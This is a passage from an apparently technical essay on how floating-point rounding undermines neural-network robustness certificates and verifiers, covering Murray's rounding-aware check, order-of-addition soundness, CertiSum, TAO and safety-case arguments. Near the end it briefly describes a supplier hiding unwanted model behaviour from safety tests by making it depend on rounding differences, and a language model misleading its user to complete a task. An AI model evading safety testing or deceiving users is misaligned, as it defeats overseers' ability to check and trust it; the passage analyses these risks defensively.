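Murray's results for normally trained networks fit this pattern. Murray tested Tobler's verified certifier on its three original float32 networks, for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Searching close to the boundaries between classes, Murray found false certificates for all three networks and confirmed each one in exact arithmetic. But their radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so two different images are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A certificate with such a small radius therefore covers at most one such image. False certificates appeared at larger radii in float16 and at much smaller ones in float64.

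For every test image with a certificate at the standard radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for FashionMNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), Murray also searched nearby for ordinary 256-level images that the network classified differently. The search found none for the normally trained networks. It could have missed some, but the result gives no reason to think that rounding often falsifies standard certificates for such networks.

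The same search did find false certificates after Murray altered the networks to magnify rounding. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and 9,549 of the 10,000 images received certificates at the standard radius. At least 24 of those were false. The altered FashionMNIST network produced at least 204 false certificates, and the altered CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370.

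The general cause is cancellation. The altered networks contain large terms that cancel in exact arithmetic, but adding them in float32 erases some of the small differences between classes. The terms do not affect L, so the certifier cannot detect the problem.

Murray made these changes deliberately, so they do not show that ordinary training produces such networks. The risk is greater for a company that gets a network from a supplier it does not trust, because the accuracy and the number of certificates would look normal.

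### A check that allows for rounding

Murray could not simply replace L with a Lipschitz constant for the rounded program. Rounding makes the program's output move in small jumps, so a minute change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the output. The new check keeps the exact-arithmetic constant and bounds the rounding error separately. For an image x and a radius ε, it works as follows:

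1. **Limit the size of the values.** No input in the neighbourhood is longer than ‖x‖ + ε. Each layer multiplies this length by at most the norm of its weight matrix, then adds at most the length of its bias vector. This gives a size limit r for every layer.
2. **Rule out overflow.** From r and the rounding error so far, the check bounds every product and sum in the next layer. If any of them might exceed the largest finite number, it refuses to certify the image.
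3. **Bound the rounding error.** If D is the largest possible difference between the exact and computed values entering a layer, the difference leaving it is at most αD + β. The factor α is slightly more than the norm of the weight matrix. The term β covers the layer's own rounding and grows with the number of inputs, the unit roundoff and r.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer.** D starts at zero because the network receives the input exactly. In the last layer, a similar formula turns D into a bound on the error in the margin.
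5. **Compare the margin with the total.** The image gets a certificate only if, for every rival,

margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Here the margin is the computed one, E₁ bounds its rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at any other input in the neighbourhood. The proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, which can reduce the margin by at most E₁, then to the exact margin at another input, which can reduce it by at most Lε, and then to the computed margin at that input, which can reduce it by at most E₂.

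Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, so Lε is 0.36. If E₁ is 0.03 and E₂ is 0.04, the top class has to lead by more than 0.43. A lead of 0.50 is enough. If the lead is 0.40, the image passes the old check but fails the new one, so it gets no certificate, although it may well be robust.

The bound covers every input in the neighbourhood and any order of additions within a dot product. The error analyses by Beuzeville and colleagues and by El arar and colleagues apply to one input at a time and assume that nothing overflows.

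Murray's check rejected every false certificate that the searches found. It issued no certificates for the altered networks at the standard radii, so it also rejected any true ones.

### The cost in certificates

The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and with a certificate. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced one. The last two columns use additional measurements from a float64 run.

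| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32 check | With measured error at the image | With measured sizes as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.28 | 95.31 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 78.94 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 25.57 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.97 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 69.74 | 70.06 |

Allowing for rounding reduced the certified share of images by less than 3 percentage points on four of the networks, but by more than half on CIFAR-10. The share of CIFAR-10 images with certificates, including misclassified ones, fell from 46.1% to 18.9%.

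Network size does not explain this loss, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input, while Lε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. On average, the rounding terms were 109% of Lε for CIFAR-10 and 8% for EMNIST-ByClass.

Wider layers also increase the loss of certificates. In networks that Murray trained on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as the width increased from 128 to 1,024 units per layer.

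Much of the loss comes from pessimistic bounds, and engineers can recover some of it before deployment. They run each test image in both float32 and float64 and measure the difference between the values that enter the last layer. That difference plus the float64 run's very small worst-case error gives a much tighter limit on the error at that image, which reduces E₁. They cannot measure E₂ directly because it covers inputs that nobody has run, but measuring the sizes of the values inside the network gives smaller limits in step 1, which also reduces E₂. These measurements recovered more than half of the loss on CIFAR-10 and kept the loss on HIGGS to at most 1.4 points.

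The number format matters even more. In float64, no network lost any certificates when the check allowed for rounding. In float16, where rounding is far more dangerous, the check certified none of the standard test images.

Murray also computed L faster by calculating the matrix norms in float64 and adding a bound on the rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of 19 hours. Certifying an image then takes a few milliseconds.

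### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a set of verification tools from ETH Zurich, is one of the few that account for rounding in the network. Its project page describes it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for an optimisation solver that two of its methods use. One component, GPUPoly, runs on graphics processors. It bounds each unit from above and below by linear functions of earlier values, and does all its calculations in interval arithmetic. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) states that GPUPoly's results hold for every rounding mode and order of operations.

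GPUPoly accounts for the network's rounding by slightly widening the range of every product. The amount of widening depends on the number format of the analysis, which is normally float64, so the guarantee applies to a network that also runs in float64. Running the analysis in float32 gives a guarantee for float32 networks, but the analysis's own rounding is then coarser.

To separate these two effects, Murray modified GPUPoly to do its analysis in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network's products. This version doesn't fully allow for float32 rounding in the additions, so its results are somewhat too favourable to GPUPoly. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method verified and the network classified correctly:

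| Network | Murray's check for float32, with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic assumed | GPUPoly, modified for float32 | GPUPoly, analysis in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

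GPUPoly's bounds for CIFAR-10 were better than Murray's in exact arithmetic, but GPUPoly lost this advantage when it accounted for float32 rounding. Murray attributes this to GPUPoly adding a rounding allowance to every product, because these allowances build up through the depth and width of the network. Murray's check was also faster, taking 2–16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly took 92–547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

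GPUPoly's task was easier in one respect, because the neighbourhoods it verified lie entirely inside Murray's. But all five networks were trained to have small global Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method. On ordinary networks, that method might certify very little even in exact arithmetic. GPUPoly also handles convolutional and residual networks. Müller and colleagues used it to prove robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million units, a type of network that Murray did not test.

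### What the guarantee leaves out

Murray tested only dense networks, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer. The theory also requires activation functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU but not tanh or GELU. Residual connections and separate normalisation steps add rounding errors that the bound does not include, so the method does not yet cover transformers. Murray expects each of these to need only one extra term.

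Murray checked the main mathematical results in Rocq, a proof assistant, taking standard facts about matrix norms as given. The Python program that issues the certificates has not been formally verified. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the program, and Murray audited it and compared its exact-arithmetic results with those of Tobler's verified certifier. A programming error could still produce a false certificate, even though the theorem is correct.

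The theorem also assumes that the hardware and software follow the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow violates this assumption in float32 and float64 by replacing results extremely close to zero with zero, with no supported way to turn this off. Murray therefore ran the experiments on other software. A version of the theory covers this behaviour, but Murray has not checked it in Rocq. Programs that merge several operations into one, or run on specialised low-precision chips, may round in ways that neither version covers.

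## Guarantees that depend on the order of additions

A verifier can account for rounding and still give a false guarantee if the deployed program adds the same numbers in a different order. The rounding bound in Murray's check holds for every order, but that is unusual. In 2025, Szász and colleagues argued that none of the leading verifiers they knew of could guarantee the safety of a deployed network.

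### Sound for the function or for the program

Suppose a verifier computes a lower limit a and an upper limit b for a network's output over a set of inputs X. Let f(x) be the exact output, and let fₑ(x) be the output of the program running in deployment environment e. Szász and colleagues distinguish two properties:

- **Theoretical soundness:** a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in X.
- **Practical soundness:** a ≤ fₑ(x) ≤ b for every x in X and every environment e in which the program may run.

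A verifier that is sound in theory can still be wrong, because its own arithmetic also rounds. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine small test problems with known answers. They switched off the features that search directly for counterexamples, to test only the proof methods. α,β-CROWN wrongly declared two unsafe networks safe on a CPU and one on a GPU. PyRAT made two such errors on a GPU, where it has no protection against rounding. With protection on, it solved only one problem within the five-minute limit.

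Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic, although they did not trace them to particular operations. Their solver, JET, rounds every range outwards on both kinds of processor. It made no errors but solved only two of the nine problems within the time limit. JET is also designed only for theoretical soundness, since its ranges enclose the values the network would produce in exact arithmetic.

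### A sum of three numbers

Interval analysis with outward rounding is theoretically sound. It also encloses the program's result if the program uses the same number format and adds in the same order. At each addition, the program rounds to the nearest representable number, which cannot be below the analysis's rounded-down lower bound or above its rounded-up upper bound. The program's value therefore stays inside the interval after every addition.

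Szász and colleagues prove that this can fail when the orders differ, using the numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision. The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides, gives the following results:

| Order of additions | Program's result | Range from interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
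| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 only |

A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice loses both ones to rounding and returns 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the ones first does no rounding, so its range contains only 2⁵³ + 2. That is the exact mathematical sum, but the range excludes the value the program returns.

A difference in precision has the same effect. In float32, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, but a verifier working in double precision gets a range that contains only 100,000,001. Such discrepancies are tiny compared with the numbers being added, but a later cancellation can make them large relative to the result.

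The verifier could avoid the error in the three-number example by using one of the other orders, but it cannot try every order in a real network. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, about 34 million ways to add ten, and more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to add the 784 products in the first layer of a typical MNIST classifier. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness, and they conjecture that the problem is NP-hard.

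Müller and colleagues had tried to cover all orders in their 2020 verifier, GPUPoly. They describe moving each term of a sum to the next floating-point number, in whichever direction widens the range. Taken literally, this rule handles the three-number sum but fails for some longer ones. For 2⁵³ and four ones, it lowers 2⁵³ by 1 and each one by about 10⁻¹⁶. If the verifier then adds the ones first, its lower limit is 2⁵³ + 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ returns 2⁵³, which is below that limit. Widening each term once is not enough because the number of roundings that can affect a term grows with the length of the sum.

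### Ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues also tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, using an MNIST classifier and 100 test images. They had designed their test networks to behave differently depending on the deployment environment, such as the order or precision of the additions. Every configuration missed at least some of this behaviour.

One counterexample refutes a claim of practical soundness, so the result settles the question for these ten configurations. It does not show how often the problem arises by accident, though Murray's searches suggest that it is rare in normally trained networks. The main danger is again an untrusted supplier, especially one who knows which verifier the customer uses and how the verifier's environment differs from the production environment.

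### Fixing the order

One remedy is to choose an order of additions and a number format, verify that specific calculation, and make the deployed program use the same order and format. Interval analysis is then enough for the verification.

The engineer first has to find out the order, which software libraries seldom document. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) mentions FPRev, a tool that infers the order from compiled programs. The paper reconstructs by hand how one version of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, adds up a list on one Apple computer. NumPy's inner routine adds fewer than eight numbers one after another, but for longer stretches it keeps eight running totals within blocks of 128. The reconstruction matched the library's real output bit for bit. The result applies to that version on that machine, so an update could make it outdated.

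Adding in a fixed order also takes longer. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects reported slowdowns for systems that do this for language models and other networks. The extra time ranges from under 1% to about 110% of the normal running time. EasyScale adds the least, but its extra time rises to 236% when it has to give the same results on different types of GPU.

Fixing the order of additions does not guarantee identical results on chips from different manufacturers, because the chips round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix products differently. For example, the standard for MXFP4, a 4-bit format, defines how to store the numbers and what the exact dot product is. It lets the chip maker choose the precision of the running sum, the rounding and the order of operations, so two compliant chips can return different results.

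### Making the order irrelevant

If no addition rounds, every order gives the same result. Rhyner and colleagues use this to make training in MXFP4 identical on different hardware. In MXFP4, each stored value is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and each block of 32 values shares a scale that is a power of two. All the products in a dot product are therefore whole multiples of one small unit. Float32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, so if the multiples are m₁ to mₙ and

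|m₁| + … + |mₙ| < 2²⁴,

every partial sum fits, whatever the order. Very large and very small units need a separate check.

When all blocks have the same scale, every product is a whole multiple of a quarter of the combined scale, and no multiple exceeds 12 × 12 = 144. Any sum of up to 116,508 products is then exact. If some products have a combined scale 1,024 times the smallest one, their multiples can reach 147,456, and the guarantee covers only 113 such products. Whether a sum is exact therefore depends on the data, and CertiSum checks this while the program runs. During 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model, 99.2% of the matrix-product outputs needed no more than 24 bits.

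CertiSum uses slower exact arithmetic to recompute the outputs it cannot certify. For attention and most of the products that update the weights, it uses exact arithmetic from the start. The 200 training steps gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. In tests on three models, the method added 12% to 77% to the time per step. A verifier for such a system would no longer need to consider different orders of addition, though CertiSum itself does not verify anything about the network's answers.

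Fixed-point arithmetic achieves much the same thing more simply, because adding integers involves no rounding. The chip may round each product before the addition, but that rounding does not depend on the order. The order does matter on hardware that replaces any sum that is too large with the largest available number. If that number is 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, but 100 if the subtraction comes first. The designer therefore has to rule out overflow in every partial sum, as Aster's range analysis is meant to do for small controllers.

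In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify networks for processors that have only integer arithmetic. They encode the program's exact bit-level behaviour as an optimisation problem, so the network they verify is the one that runs. The method suits small embedded systems better than large models, which mostly run on floating-point hardware. Converting a network to short integers can also reduce its accuracy.

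### Verifying the program code

A program in a language such as C states each operation and its order, so engineers could verify the code instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(|x| + 1), to show what this can reveal. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x rises, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The addition in the divisor should give 16.00000286, but float32 rounds this up to 16.00000381, so the divisor grows proportionally more than x.

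To test whether existing tools can handle such code, Manino and colleagues assembled NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check and a known answer, which the researchers established by trying every possible input or by building the program to have that answer.

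They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on the collection. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. This is a serious problem for tools meant to provide proof. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for standard mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying code for these functions did not visibly improve the results.

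The tools may get better, partly because of the benchmark. Most improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. The new version has been part of the main annual competition for software verifiers since the 2026 edition, but its effect has been more moderate so far.

Even a perfect verifier of this type would cover only the code it was given. Compilers can reorder additions if the developer allows it, and C's mathematical functions can give slightly different results on different systems. GPU software may choose among several routines while the program runs. The usual file formats for exchanging networks do not record these details, so someone has to write the C version and make sure the deployed system uses it.

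### Covering every order

A bound that holds for all orders is easy to compute if it does not have to be tight. The familiar worst-case bound is one, and for a sum of n numbers it equals

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, this comes to just over 2, so the bound puts the result between about 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4. That range includes the value that interval analysis missed. If the conjecture about NP-hardness is correct, it must concern tighter bounds than this one. In Murray's tests, how much a verifier lost by using loose bounds varied widely between networks.

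In slides from February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that also aim to cover every order of addition. According to Szász, they are the only verifiers able to bound the behaviour that the earlier ones missed. Szász described the work as in preparation for publication, but no paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence yet of how tight their bounds are, how long they take or how large a network they can handle.

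### Accepting results within a tolerance

*TAO* handles differences in the order of additions by checking individual results instead of proving a property of the network in advance. It is meant for customers who pay a provider to run a model with public weights and want to know whether the provider really ran it. Since runs of the same model on different GPUs rarely match exactly, TAO accepts a result if every operation stays within its own error tolerance.

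A check proceeds as follows:

1. The provider returns the answer with a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the input and the output.
2. Anyone may rerun the model and challenge the result during a set period. If nobody does, the result stands.
3. After a challenge, the provider splits the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose outputs differ by too much. They repeat this until a single operation remains. For models with thousands of operations, splitting in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds.
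4. The two sides agree on that operation's inputs, so only its own rounding is in dispute. A result outside the theoretical error bound counts as wrong. If the result is inside the bound, a committee recomputes the operation and votes, using a stricter threshold based on measurements.

The theoretical bound for a sum can be the worst-case formula above or a probabilistic √n bound like that of Beuzeville and colleagues. The probabilistic bound uses λ = 4, which gives a factor of about 4√(n − 1)·u and a confidence of at least 99.93%. For a sum of 4,096 terms in float32, the worst-case bound is 0.024% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, and the probabilistic bound is 0.0015%.

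To set the measured thresholds, the researchers ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. For every operation, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs and recorded how the differences were distributed. At each point of the distribution, they took the highest value across all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by three as a safety margin.

Measured errors in Qwen3-8B were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The gap was about as large for BERT-large, an older language model. For the image classifier ResNet-152, both the errors and the bounds were typically around 10⁻⁵.

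The researchers then tested whether a dishonest provider could change a model's answer while keeping every operation within its tolerance. The table shows how often their attack succeeded:

| Tolerance for each operation | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 30.6% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Measured threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many small errors, each permitted by the worst-case bound, can therefore add up to a different answer. The measured thresholds prevented this even when loosened threefold, and they caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model. But they are statistical limits measured on four types of Nvidia GPU, so an honest run on another chip could exceed them. The tests also used float32, with the GPUs' faster low-precision modes switched off.

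TAO also does not guarantee that two honest runs will produce the same text, because rounding differences well within the tolerances can still reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

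## The arguments for and against using the analysis as safety evidence

A tolerance check such as TAO's can show that a provider ran the right model. To show that a system is safe, an engineer also has to connect the accuracy of the arithmetic to what the system does in the world. The argument is a chain of five claims:

1. The analysis has found every numerically vulnerable operation in the network.
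2. It has bounded their combined effect on the output, for all the inputs the system will meet and in its deployment environment.
3. The running program therefore matches the learned function to within a known error.
4. The learned function meets its requirement, with enough room to spare for that error.
5. The whole system, including its sensors, its other software and the people who operate it, is therefore safe.

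Numerical analysis can supply the first three claims. It contributes only one number to claim 4, the size of the error that the requirement must allow for. The rest of the evidence for claim 4 has to come from tests on real data or from proofs about the learned function, and claim 5 needs a safety assessment of the whole system.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and safe braking requires an estimate accurate to within 2 metres. If the learned function is never wrong by more than 1.9 metres and rounding never adds more than 0.05 metres, the program is never wrong by more than 1.95 metres. The rounding bound would still hold if the learned function could be wrong by 5 metres, but the car may then crash.

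Claim 1 matters less than it seems to, because a sound bound includes every rounding and so leads to claim 3 even if nobody has listed the vulnerable operations. The list alone does not lead to claim 3, since many small errors from unlisted operations can add up, so it is mainly useful for repairs.

### The case for the analysis

Rounding is one of the few sources of failure that engineers can sometimes rule out completely. A trained network is unusually well suited to this analysis because its weights no longer change, most of its operations are additions and multiplications, and each of those has a known error limit on hardware that follows the floating-point standard. An engineer can check all of these operations without understanding what any weight represents. Nobody can list all the situations a car will meet, or all the misleading patterns a network has picked up from its training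 data.

Testing can also miss rare numerical failures. If one input in a million triggers a failure, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including one. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million tests without a failure, all on inputs typical of real use. Even that would not protect against someone who searches for the failing inputs.

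The third argument is that proofs about the exact network do not cover the running one unless something connects the two, which is how rounding can falsify a robustness certificate. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out what such a connection could look like. Their report is the result of a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. They give three conditions, from strongest to weakest:

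- The trained and the deployed model give the same output for every input.
- Their outputs never differ by more than a small amount ε.
- Their outputs agree, or are close, only on average or for most inputs.

If the first condition holds, everything proved about the trained model also holds for the deployed one, but rounding differences usually prevent that condition from holding. A rounding bound can establish the second condition, which is enough for the distance estimate above.

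The number of a classifier's answers that rounding can change depends on how often the top two scores are close, as well as on the size of the error in the scores. Rounding can change the class only where the top score's lead is at most twice the error bound, so the program's error rate is at most the exact function's error rate plus the share of inputs with such a small lead. If the exact function is wrong on 3% of inputs and 0.1% have a lead that small, the program is wrong on at most 3.1%.

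### Testing the deployed program instead

Engineers could avoid much of this work by testing the final program on the hardware that will run it. Cima and colleagues recommend this for properties that are hard to carry over from the training computers. The measured error then includes the effects of conversion, shorter number formats and rounding.

Statistical theory can extend such a result to new inputs. Cima and colleagues cite a classical bound on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the n examples used to measure its error. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the gap is at most

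√((d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here d measures how many different labellings the architecture can produce. For ReLU networks, d grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. The bound does not depend on how training went, so engineers can apply it without trusting the training software. But it needs a lot of data. If d is 100,000 and the confidence is 95%, the gap is at most 55 percentage points with a million examples, and 8.7 points with 100 million.

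Direct testing is good evidence about average performance, and a separate rounding bound may add little there. But testing does not replace the bound when a requirement covers every input, as in the safety proof for a cruise controller. The statistical guarantee applies to a mathematical function, so Cima and colleagues still have to assume that the hardware computes that function correctly apart from precision errors. Flight hardware may also be too slow to run very large test sets. A new software version that adds numbers in a different order has to be tested again, whereas a bound that covers every order remains valid.

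### When the learned function is wrong

The most obvious objection is that a network can compute the wrong function even when its arithmetic is accurate. For example, one reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested failed the same maths problems in every float32 setting.

Defenders of the analysis can accept this point, because they need to claim only that evidence about the learned function is weaker if nobody knows how closely the program follows it. The objection does refute any argument that goes straight from claim 3 to claim 5. It is also a reason to spend most of the effort on claim 4 once the rounding error is small. For example, reducing the error of the distance estimate from 0.05 to 0.0005 metres is pointless if the network sometimes misses a car completely.

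A learned function can also be right on all its data and still be unstable, meaning that a tiny change to an input makes its answer wrong. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that for some problems this happens to every network of a given size, although a larger network could be both accurate and stable. The instability is in the exact function, so it would remain even if the computer never rounded.

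### Why accurate networks can be unstable

The proof uses a simple family of problems with two classes, 0 and 1. Each input has at least two coordinates, and the correct class depends only on the first. The classes alternate in bands that get narrower towards zero. In one example, inputs with a first coordinate between ½ and 1 are in class 0, those between ⅓ and ½ are in class 1, those between ¼ and ⅓ are in class 0, and so on.

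The second coordinate of the data is a misleading clue to the class. It is 0 for every point in class 0 and a tiny number δ for every point in class 1. A network can therefore classify all the data correctly by dividing this coordinate by δ. But changing the coordinate by δ then reverses the network's answer, even though the correct class stays the same.

A stable network would have to use the first coordinate, and a small network can't follow that many bands. If the second coordinate is 0 for all points, they lie on a line. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight sections, and there are at most

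M = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) …

of them, where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. Within one section the output only rises or only falls, so it cannot match three neighbouring points with classes 0, 1 and 0. A network with one hidden layer of 10 units has at most 11 sections. Given 33 points with alternating classes, at least one section contains three of them, and the network gets at least one point wrong.

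The theorem applies to ReLU networks with at least one hidden layer. Engineers may choose any layer sizes, but the sizes must then stay fixed. The r training points and s validation points are independent random draws from one of the specially constructed distributions, and there must be enough of them:

r + s ≥ C × max(p⁻³, (qM)^(3/2)).

C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open, p is the accepted chance that the conclusions fail, and q is the number of data points on which the network will be unstable. Under these conditions, three things are true at once with probability greater than 1 − p:

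1. Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation data correctly.
2. For every network of that size, there is a tiny change to at most two coordinates that gives a wrong output on at least q of the data points. The same change works for all q points.
3. Some other network is correct on all the data and on everything within a small distance of them.

The second conclusion also applies to networks trained on deliberately altered inputs, a common defence called adversarial training. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that for these problems such training can increase stability only by reducing accuracy. More data does not help either, because the stable network has to grow with the data set.

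### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract, which describes the result as an explanation of why deep learning is unstable in general. The theorem shows that certain classification problems exist, but gives no reason to think that recognising tumours or pedestrians is one of them. There are uncountably many of these problems, but this is a weak claim because varying a single number between ½ and 1 already produces uncountably many. The distributions are also chosen to suit the size of the change, so that the misleading clue is always small enough.

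The theorem also requires a large amount of data. The fully connected test network of Beuzeville and colleagues has three hidden layers of 500 units, which makes M about 126 million. For a two-class network with the same hidden layers, the theorem would require about 1.4 trillion × C data points, even for q = 1. MNIST has 70,000 images, so the theorem does not apply to networks and data sets of this size unless C is extremely small.

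The guarantee for the stable network also covers only a very small distance, (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the larger of r and s, divided by p. Doubling the size of both data sets makes this distance 16 times smaller.

For a given network, direct evidence is better than the theorem. A valid robustness certificate shows that the network is stable around a particular image, and a successful attack shows that it is not. The theorem gives reason not to treat high accuracy as a sign of stability, and not to expect better training to fix a network that is too small for its task.

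A second theorem in the paper assumes that a training program can read its data to any number of digits but never exactly. For any such program, even one that makes random choices, there are training sets for which a nearly optimal network exists but the program has a probability as close to ½ as one likes of failing to find that network's outputs. The points from the first proof suggest why. A small network can fit them if δ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but not if δ is exactly 0, and a program that has read only 50 digits cannot distinguish the two cases. This is again a worst-case result, and which training sets are difficult depends on the program.

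### Sensitivity at a decision boundary

A further objection is that every useful classifier must be sensitive somewhere. If its scores change continuously and it puts two images in different classes, its top two scores must be equal at some point between those images. At that point, the smallest rounding error can decide the class. A rule that rejected every network with a vulnerable operation would therefore reject every useful classifier.

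ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, allows for this by treating stability and sensitivity as separate properties. Stability is how much the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much it varies. A network should ignore noise but respond to changes that carry information. (A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition and appears to be a mistake.) The standard recommends requiring stability only where the expected behaviour is regular. For example, an engineer can require it for small rotations of a clear photograph of a car, but not for a picture halfway between a car and a lorry.

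Numerical analysis can show how small the top class's lead over the runner-up has to be before rounding can change the class. The system can detect inputs with leads that small while it runs and pass them to a person or a slower, more accurate program, or choose the more cautious of the two actions. If both actions are acceptable, as in the proof for the three-action cruise controller, the system doesn't need to handle the input differently.

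This answers the objection for rounding, but it does not help when a decision boundary is in the wrong place, because the network may then choose the wrong class by a large margin.

### Bounds that are too loose to use

Claim 2 is hardest to establish for large networks. For a transformer the size of GPT-2, the bound by Budzinskiy and colleagues allows errors far larger than the correct output. Such a bound is true but does not support claim 3. It is not evidence against the network either, because the real errors may be tiny.

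One reply is to use limits that are only probably true, or that come from measurements. These limits are much tighter, but claim 3 then becomes a statistical statement about the inputs and hardware in the test. That may be good enough for a translation service. It is less convincing where attackers can choose the inputs, because they can look for cases the measurements missed.

Engineers could also switch to integer arithmetic, which lets them verify the exact calculation that will run. Claim 3 then holds with zero error, however large the network is. The difficulty shifts to claim 4, because shorter numbers may make the network less accurate, and proving anything useful about a large integer network is still very hard.

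Engineers can also design the system to depend less on the large network. For instance, the network could propose actions while a much smaller program blocks any that break a safety rule. Only the smaller program then needs a strict error bound. This works for machines with a clear rule, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. It does not improve the network's proposals, and if the program keeps blocking them, the system may be useless even though it is safe.

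The objection currently succeeds for a large model without such a check. Scanning for undefined operations or ranking fragile layers can still help engineers find faults, but neither establishes claim 3.

### Harm without arithmetic error

Capable models can cause harm that has little to do with numerical precision. A language model may carry out every operation exactly as intended and still explain how to make a weapon, or mislead its user in order to complete a task, because that is the output of the function it learned. Running the model in float32 would only make the harmful answer more repeatable.

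Arithmetic can still affect such behaviour. A developer may test a model for dangerous answers on one type of processor and then offer it to the public on another. Since rounding differences can change a model's text, a refusal in the test does not guarantee a refusal in use. A supplier could also try to hide unwanted behaviour from a test by deliberately making it depend on such differences, as Szász and colleagues did with their image classifiers.

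A close match between the tested and deployed programs makes the safety tests more informative, but not more thorough. The numerical analysis compares the program only with the same program run in exact arithmetic, so it won't detect behaviour that the developer never thought to test for.

Claim 4 also needs a precise requirement, which most uses of a language model lack. Without one, even a perfect bound on rounding error could not support the claim.

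### What standards and regulators ask for

The standard 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling. It describes three steps, in which engineers model all the system's possible behaviours mathematically, state a requirement precisely, and apply a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or no result. Taken literally, the first step requires modelling the rounding too, because a model that assumes exact arithmetic leaves out some of the program's behaviour.

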